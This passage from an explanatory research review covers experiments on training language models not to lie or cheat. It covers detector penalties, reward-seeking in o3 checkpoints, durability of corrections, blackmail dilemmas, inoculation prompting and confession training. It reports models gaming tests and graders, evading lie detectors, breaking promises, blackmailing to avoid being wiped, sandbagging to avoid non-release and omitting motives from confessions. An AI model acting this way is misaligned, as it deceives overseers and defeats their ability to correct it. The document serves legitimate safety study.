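Here *R* is the reward, *D* measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the starting model tells a certain kind of lie once in a thousand answers. For a model that always tells such lies, *D* is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.9. If the reward is 1 higher for those lies than for the truth, lying scores higher overall when β is 0.1, because the penalty is 0.69. When β is 0.2, the penalty is 1.38, and telling the truth scores higher.

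Those numbers are invented, but Cundy and Gleave's experiment showed the same pattern. With a detector that flagged about 70% of lies, about 90% of the answers were lies that the detector missed when β was below 0.05. Lying fell toward zero as β rose. With a detector that flagged about 90% of lies, β made much less difference. This sort of penalty keeps a model close to the starting model, so it protects honesty only if the starting model is honest.

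### Do larger models evade more?

The first experiment used models with up to 8 billion parameters and found no clear effect of size. Larger models could be more honest, because lies are easier to detect in their internal activity, or less honest, because larger reward models need fewer examples to learn what the detector misses.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on models with up to 405 billion parameters. When the detector flagged 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected lies made up 34% of the answers from the smallest Llama model and 14% of those from the largest. The decline with size was clear when the detector flagged at least 80% of lies, and weaker below that. They also held constant how much training changed each model, so larger models didn't look more honest just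 because they had changed less.

One undetected lie in every seven answers is still a lot, especially with a detector that catches 99% of ordinary lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues judged every model by one fixed setting instead of the setting used in its training, so the figure doesn't directly measure how many lies got past that detector. They also ran few experiments at the largest model size.

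The improvement may come more from the models than from the detector. At lower detection rates, larger reward models were better at distinguishing undetected lies and more reliably scored them above the truth, which should have led to more lying. But larger models lied less before reinforcement learning began, which seems to have offset that pressure. A large model that started out dishonest might not do as well.

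High detection rates are also harder to reach in practice than in these experiments, where the detector learned from the same kind of conversation it later screened. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on other data, the detectors could still catch 90% of the lies, but they also flagged more than 30% of truthful answers from Alibaba's Qwen models. A developer could reduce these false alarms by making the detector less strict, but it would then catch fewer lies, and the first experiment showed what can happen when a detector catches less than 75% of them.

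### A penalty that mostly stopped cheating

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, penalized cheating directly. They gave a small Qwen model programming problems and let it edit both its program and the tests, with instructions to pass the tests "by any means necessary". A detector that read the model's internal activity gave each solution a score ψ between 0 and 1 for how much it looked like cheating. The reward was:

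*R* − λψ

*R* was 1 if the solution passed the visible tests and 0 if it failed, and λ set the size of the penalty. A different model judged which solutions actually cheated, so a drop in that model's count couldn't be just the result of the detector missing more cheating.

| Penalty (λ) | Reward for passing by cheating, if fully detected | Reward for an honest failure | Share of passing solutions that cheated |
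|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 82–91% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 81% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 2–3% |
| 10 | −9 | 0 | 1–5% |

With a penalty of 0.5, cheating earned more reward than an honest failure even when the detector flagged it with full confidence, so the model had no incentive to hide it. The girl in the first worked example was in the same position when the penalty was 1, and she kept taking biscuits openly. Larger penalties made the model stop cheating in nearly every case and also made it more useful. The share of attempts that passed honestly rose from 5–8% without a penalty to 27–32%, and more attempts also passed a hidden set of tests.

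The result is consistent with the lie-detector experiments, because this detector was accurate and stayed accurate as the model changed. With a cruder detector, cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions by the 240th update. With the accurate detector, the good results lasted throughout training, but Jiang and colleagues trained the model for only 360 updates and didn't test what it would do after the penalty ended.

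### Penalizing one habit at a time

A grader can also reward bad habits that nobody has thought to penalize. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained one model to reply to counseling patients and another to write stories. Reward models based on human preferences scored the outputs. Every five updates, another language model read a sample of the outputs, looked for habits that the reward model seemed to reward, and wrote a penalty for at most one new habit. A judge then applied all the current penalties to every output.

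In the counseling task, the most common bad habits became much rarer once the system penalized them, but continued at a low rate until the end of training. Less common ones disappeared within a few updates. Once a habit no longer appeared in any output, the system removed the penalty for it.

Unpenalized habits kept spreading. In training without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With the changing penalties, it rose in the same way at first and fell only after a penalty explicitly covered that habit. By the end of training without penalties, over 90% of replies showed at least one of the habits on the final list. The story-writing model put the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt.

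Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the grader by retraining the counseling reward model on about 15,000 new pairs of replies that showed what was wrong with the habits they had found. The model trained with the new grader still developed bad habits, most of them new, and its counseling again got worse while its score went up.

These models weren't hiding anything, since the judge could detect a habit like starting replies with "Okay" as soon as someone told it to look. But a developer who checked only for the habits already on the list could conclude that the model had improved when it had replaced one fault with another. Penalties helped here because the list kept growing. On an outside test of counseling quality, the model trained with penalties scored 3.84 late in training, and the one trained without them scored 3.39.

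### What if the grader wanted something else?

A model may stop cheating only because it has learned that its grader dislikes cheating. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what language models believed about the grader, much as an experimenter can withdraw a threat and see whether a child still holds back.

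Telling a model in its instructions that the grader now rewards different behavior doesn't work well, because a capable model may infer that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues instead trained a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described what the grader rewards. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so the model couldn't imitate an example.

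They also had to rule out an innocent explanation. A model that hears that graders like a certain style of code may use it because it assumes that users like it too. So they made two copies of the same model and had the documents set the grader against somebody else, such as the company's leadership. In one copy's documents, the grader wanted a behavior *f* and the leadership wanted the opposite. In the other's, they swapped places. The gap between the copies is:

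rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and the leadership doesn't − rate of *f* when the leadership wants *f* and the grader doesn't

A model that ignores both the grader and the leadership has a gap of zero. One that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the leadership has a gap of −100.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints (saved copies) from the training of OpenAI's o3 model. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its programming task only by using that tool.

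| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done and the leadership wanted honesty | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty and the leadership wanted the task done | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promise almost every time when it believed that the grader cared only about the task, even though it also believed that the company's leaders demanded honesty. In the language of toddler research, its honesty was situational, though anyone who saw only the 9% might have called it trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to avoid bad consequences, gave a similar result.

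In tests of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the gaps that involved the grader grew during training. This growth was clear on average over 14 sets of programming tasks, but weak or uncertain on some of them. The gaps changed little when the documents set users against the leadership without mentioning the grader. This suggests that late checkpoints had not simply absorbed the documents better, since that should have widened both kinds of gap.

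Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but it failed on three of four sets of tasks for a model trained to please users. It also worked as expected on a model other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. That model's gap in favor of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

The experiment shows why a penalty might fail to produce lasting honesty. If a model like the late checkpoint loses points for breaking a promise, it may learn only that this grader penalizes broken promises. Further training wouldn't correct this, because keeping promises to satisfy the grader would earn the same score as keeping them out of honesty. The experiment doesn't show that penalties caused the late checkpoint's dependence on the grader. The training rewarded success at tasks and included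 no safety training, so these checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released.

### How long does the improvement last?

Developers usually keep training a model after correcting a fault, and others may train it more once it is public. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested whether corrections survive further training. They gave models one of two faults. Some models followed planted hints to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. Others were trained on insecure computer code and then gave harmful replies to all sorts of questions.

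They compared three main ways of removing the fault. One was to train the model on examples of good answers. Another was reinforcement learning, which rewarded good answers and penalized bad ones. The third was a new version of reinforcement learning that sometimes started the model partway through a bad answer and rewarded it for recovering. The table gives the results for a model with 20 billion parameters:

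| How often the model misbehaved | Good examples | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong hints, right after the correction | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| After 2,000 examples of following hints | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |
| Gave harmful replies, right after the correction | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
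| After 18,000 examples of insecure code | 14.8% | 6.3% | Under 2% |

The second row is closest to what happens when a penalty ends. Nothing in the new examples encouraged the model to follow hints, but it followed them about twice as often afterward. It still did so far less often than before the correction (70%), and less often than the original model (26%), which had never had the fault planted in it. Unrelated training hardly affected the harmful replies.

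The third row is a harsher test because its examples taught the fault again. About the same number of examples had raised the original model's rate from 26% to 70%, but the corrected models reached only 22 to 36%. Some of the correction therefore seems to have survived, provided the two rounds of training were otherwise similar.

Two corrections can look alike at first but differ greatly in how well they last. Good examples and ordinary reinforcement learning left nearly the same rate of harmful replies, but after more training on insecure code, one rate was more than twice the other. No method was best in every case. On a smaller model that followed hints, good examples held up better than the recovery method against 2,000 bad examples.

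In the experiment with hints, the correct answers were known, so the penalty didn't depend on a fallible detector. He et al. therefore measured how well a correction lasts when the model has little chance to learn evasion. If the correction relied on a weaker detector, some of the misbehavior could be hidden from the start, and some of the rest could come back later.

### Would frontier models do the same?

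Most of these experiments used small models and artificial tasks. In the lie-detector experiments, every judge had to choose between a true answer and a false one, whereas real judges mostly compare answers that differ in many other ways. All the lies contradicted something in the conversation, so another model could have detected them by reading it. Lies about information that only the model has would be harder to catch. In the programming experiment, the model's instructions encouraged cheating, which probably made cheating more common at the start and easier to discover during training.

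Some differences make evasion more likely in frontier training. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models have been shrinking the penalty for drift. With a detector that caught 70% of lies, a small penalty led to more lying. Frontier training also runs for much longer than a few hundred updates, so a model has more chances to find a rare kind of misbehavior that earns reward. But lies were easier to detect in larger models, and the largest Llama models lied less than the small ones.

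Frontier developers have also shifted much of their training from human preferences to tasks that a program can check, such as code that must pass tests. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not study that kind of training, or models that reason at length before they answer. The programming experiment is closer to that kind of training and had an encouraging result, but it used a model with only 8 billion parameters.

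The o3 checkpoints are the best evidence here about frontier training, because they come from a real training run at a leading company. Højmark and colleagues also point to signs in other companies' models. In about 5% of the training episodes that Anthropic sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of being graded, even though neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Being aware of a grader doesn't mean the model obeys it, but a model needs some idea of what its grader can see before it can deliberately behave differently where the grader can't see.

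## Do reasons, permission and safe admission change what a model learns?

A penalty for broken promises can't separate honesty from a wish to please the grader. Developers have therefore also tried adding reasons to the training examples, telling the model that cheating is allowed, and rewarding it for admitting afterwards what it did.

### Examples that give reasons

*Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training them. Its main author, Amanda Askell, argues in an interview with Valentine (2026), *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, that developers should teach models to be good the way we teach people.

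*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional dilemmas to test whether reasons help. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. The model can blackmail the employee or accept being wiped. In other dilemmas, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

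The researchers generated similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 answers in which the model had resisted temptation, and trained Sonnet 4 to imitate them. This reduced misbehavior only to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. The model resisted temptation in these answers too, but it more often explained why giving in would be wrong. Training on these answers reduced misbehavior to about 3%.

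In a third set of examples, a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. The table gives the amount of training in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehavior afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining it and giving ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
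| Advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice matched the effect of 28 times as much training on dilemmas that resembled the test. It did better than that training on a separate automated audit for many other kinds of misbehavior. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the test before releasing it. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved fairly often in very different situations. A developer who checked only the blackmail test would have overestimated how much the model had improved.

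These experiments resemble induction only in part. Parke compared boys who heard a buzzer with boys who heard a buzzer and a reason, whereas Kutasov and colleagues mostly compared examples with and without reasons, and used no penalties. This is like comparing a child who watches many other children turn down biscuits with one who also hears them say why. The researchers report similar effects from using the same dilemmas in reinforcement learning, but don't compare a penalty alone with a penalty plus a reason.

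The examples that gave reasons also differed in another way. Their extra instructions asked for openness and deference to human decisions, so the model may have learned from a more cautious character as well as from its explanations. Reasons alone don't seem to be enough. Before training on the advice, the researchers had Claude rewrite every answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, misbehavior after training was 19%, barely lower than with no training, although the unrewritten advice presumably contained some reasons too.

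The model that writes the training examples may matter too. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examined how Google's Gemini came to blackmail people in the same kind of test. For some small sets of training prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the blackmail, but deleting the prompts did not. A habit can evidently pass from one model to another through examples that don't obviously show it. This might help explain why 10,000 examples of good behavior did so little for Sonnet 4, since Claude had written them.

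Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories that show AIs behaving well and what they think as they decide what to do. Training on a large set of both reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. But afterwards the models gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. In Grusec and Goodnow's terms, the models may have perceived the message without fully accepting it, if "accepting" means anything for a model.

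### Training that rewards the opposite

The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behavior. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested what happens when later training rewards breaking rules a model has already learned. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, five rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. One version learned the rules without reasons, another learned that it had to follow them because its constitution required it, and a third learned a reason for each rule.

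The researchers then rewarded all three versions, along with the original model that hadn't learned the rules, for answering harmful requests written as math problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The models with rules reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they were at about the same level as the original. Those that had learned reasons did about as badly as those that hadn't. The small delay didn't come from the rule against harm, since a model that had learned only the other rules changed about as slowly.

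The rules did change how the models justified their answers. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models with rules first reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade knife was only a small weapon, compared with 34% for the original model. This is motivated reasoning, or arguing toward a conclusion one already favors. It also seems to happen outside experiments like this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists it among the problems behind incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests.

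In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks. The models with rules still learned to cheat, and on one set of tasks three monitoring models caught fewer of their cheats than of the original model's. The researchers think the models with rules cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot. But some of the earlier training lasted, and on tasks unlike those in the new training, the models with rules cheated about half as often as the original.

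This is evidence against relying on reasons when a grader rewards the wrong thing, but it isn't a good test of induction. The reasons appealed to loyalty to the United States. One was that the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on other countries trusting its AI. Hoffman's theory concerns what an act does to the person it hurts, and these explanations didn't mention anyone's suffering. The experiment also used one small model and trained it only once on each set of rules. An earlier comparison by Chloe Li and colleagues, which Khursheed and colleagues cite, found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret them.

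Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, meaning training intended to make models behave well, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment rather than an experimental result, so it doesn't show whether training with good reasons is an exception. But it fits one result in *Teaching Claude Why*, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a version of the dilemmas that gave the AI a name other than Claude.

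### Permission to cheat

Developers sometimes can't stop a model from cheating in training because they don't know which tasks have flaws it can exploit. Learning to cheat on programming tests can make a model deceptive in other situations, as training on insecure code can.

Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent the wider damage that cheating in training can cause, without stopping the cheating itself. Developers add an instruction during training that the exploit is allowed, then remove the instruction before people use the model. They hope that a model that cheats with permission won't learn that it is the sort of AI that breaks rules. Bem's theory predicts something similar about people. If a girl's father says she can have a biscuit, taking one gives her no reason to conclude that she is a thief.

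Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this technique in 2025, using reinforcement learning similar to the company's own. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reduced the wider misbehavior by 75 to 90% and that Anthropic began using it to train Claude.

Another, less comforting explanation is that a model given permission to cheat in every training prompt may learn to misbehave when it sees similar permission. The misbehavior may then spread less to prompts without it. In that case, the developer would have tied the bad behavior to a cue instead of changing what the model associates with cheating.

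Dubiński and colleagues found evidence of such cues. They trained models on bad examples in several ways that were supposed to limit the damage, then asked them ordinary questions, such as how to make money quickly or what they thought about women and men. They asked each question both normally and in a form that resembled the training data:

| Training | Cue in the question | Bad answers without the cue | Bad answers with it |
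|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% good conversations | Format the answer like computer code | Under 0.4% | 25% |
| GPT-4o: 20% recipes for poisonous fish dishes, 80% safe recipes | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Format the answer like computer code | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users requested for teaching | Say that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

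The second row gives the result for a single question, and the other rows average over eight. The bad answers went beyond code and fish to include contempt for women and harmful advice. In the third row, later training on good conversations removed nearly all of the problem, even with the cue. The last row is the closest to inoculation prompting, because the users' requests gave the model an innocent reason to write insecure code.

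Rates like these could matter a great deal once many people use a model. Suppose it answers a million questions, and 1% of them contain a cue that triggers bad answers 25% of the time. The model would give 2,500 bad answers, even if tests without the cue found none.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompts. Training GPT-4.1 on one set of examples made it say its name was Hitler in 31% of its answers to a question written in a particular format. When they added to the training examples an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, most of the trained models almost never said this without the instruction, but said it nearly every time with it. Some also said it often after the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, which uses many of the same words. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and the behavior returned only with instructions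 very similar to it.

If permission worked by changing what cheating means to a model, a model that already believed cheating was acceptable shouldn't need permission in every prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained a model on documents saying that this kind of cheating is compatible with good behavior. The model then expressed that belief much more often, even when someone argued against it, but the belief did not protect it from wider misbehavior once it learned to cheat. Models given permission in their training prompts behaved about as well as models that had never cheated. This fits the explanation based on cues, although the belief may have been too superficial to affect anything but what the model said. The 7-year-olds who said they would tell the truth and then lied about peeking showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did.

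Dubiński and colleagues describe a smaller experiment by Joseph Bejjani that supports the same conclusion. The inoculation prompts that best prevented bad behavior in ordinary use also triggered it most strongly when someone used them again.

But MacDiarmid's models had two advantages over most of Dubiński's, because they learned from their own outputs and reasoned before answering. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, repeating the inoculation prompt later led to bad answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training examples, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. The other cues they tried no longer triggered bad answers when GPT-4.1 had written the examples. For another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Cheating on a test may also be easier to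 excuse than writing insecure code without warning the user. Dubiński's team didn't use reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their experiments how much misbehavior inoculation has left behind in Claude.

Models like these may have learned different habits for different contexts without hiding anything, much as the girl in the earlier example felt freer when her father was out but wasn't planning to deceive him. A tester who doesn't know the cue would see the same behavior whether or not the model was hiding something. Ordinary safety training can also leave models behaving differently across contexts. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that after training on chat-like prompts, their models behaved well in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misbehavior remained in some tests where they carried out tasks on their own.

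It might also help to do the reverse of inoculation and train a model to give good answers to prompts that encourage bad ones. In an appendix, Kutasov and colleagues note that their examples of good behavior reduced misbehavior more when they followed an instruction to stop at nothing. Ariana Azarbal and colleagues have developed a related method that teaches models to resist cheating even when their instructions permit it.

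### Confessions

A parent who wants to hear about misbehavior can promise not to punish a child for admitting it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a similar promise in training. After answering a request, the model gets a second prompt to list the instructions it should have followed, state whether it followed each one, and note anything it was unsure about. A separate grader scores this report only for honesty. That score never affects the score for the main answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps whatever reward it got by cheating. In the terms used for adolescents, telling carries no punishment, so any reward for honesty is enough to favor telling.

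OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions and made-up facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all answers, not only the bad ones. The share of misbehavior left unconfessed would therefore be 11% if the model had misbehaved in 40% of its answers, but 44% if it had misbehaved in 10%. Without knowing how often the model misbehaved, readers can't use the average to judge how far to trust it when it reports doing nothing wrong.

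Graders can make mistakes about confessions too, so a model might learn to deny things convincingly, like the models that learned which lies a detector missed. OpenAI tested this by using a weak grader for both the answer and the confession. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of the wrong length, which fooled the grader. But it admitted this in its confession, and by the end of training it confessed to nearly all its failures.

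*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a calculation. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader by cheating, so cheating earns more reward on average. If the model then denies cheating, it might fool the confession's grader half the time. But the grader might accept a true confession 90% of the time, because the model can show exactly how it cheated, so confessing earns more than denying.

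Here a successful denial earns no more reward than a successful admission, whereas in the lie-detector experiments an undetected lie earned more than the truth. The argument depends on the truth being easier to support than a lie. That is plausible when a model has miscounted words, but less certain when only the model knows what it did or why.

OpenAI attributes most of the missing confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This is encouraging if the main worry is deliberate deception, but a user who relies on a wrong answer is just as badly off if the model didn't know it was wrong.

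Promising not to punish can also produce false confessions, as it did among some of the maltreated children whom Lyon and Dorado reassured. That doesn't seem to have been a big problem here. Barak and colleagues later analyzed an improved version of the training and found that when the model had behaved well, it usually didn't confess to misbehaving, before or after training. Training also made the model much more likely to say clearly that it had failed to follow an instruction when it had misbehaved.

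The results were worse on a test of sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. The instructions said that the company wouldn't release the model if it scored above 50%. After training, full confessions appeared to become less common. When the researchers read the reports, they found that in most of the cases that fell short, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. They call these cases borderline, but a developer would most want to know the motive. The model's report resembles that of the teenager who says she went to Anna's house but not that Anna's parents were away.

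Developers can also look for misbehavior in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Barak and colleagues compared this reasoning with confessions by giving a monitoring model one, the other or both. In many of the tests, the monitor did worse with confessions than with reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. Many of these tests checked whether a hint had influenced the model rather than whether the model had done anything wrong, so they weren't a very fair comparison. Confessions also work when a model writes no reasoning. But they mainly cover what developers think to ask about, while written reasoning can reveal problems nobody expected.

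OpenAI describes confessions as a way to find misbehavior. Training a model to confess doesn't make it stop misbehaving, because the rewards for the main answer stay the same. A developer could also lower the score for any answer that the model confesses to getting wrong. But that penalty would again depend on detection, this time through the confession, so training would favor whatever misbehavior the model tends not to confess.
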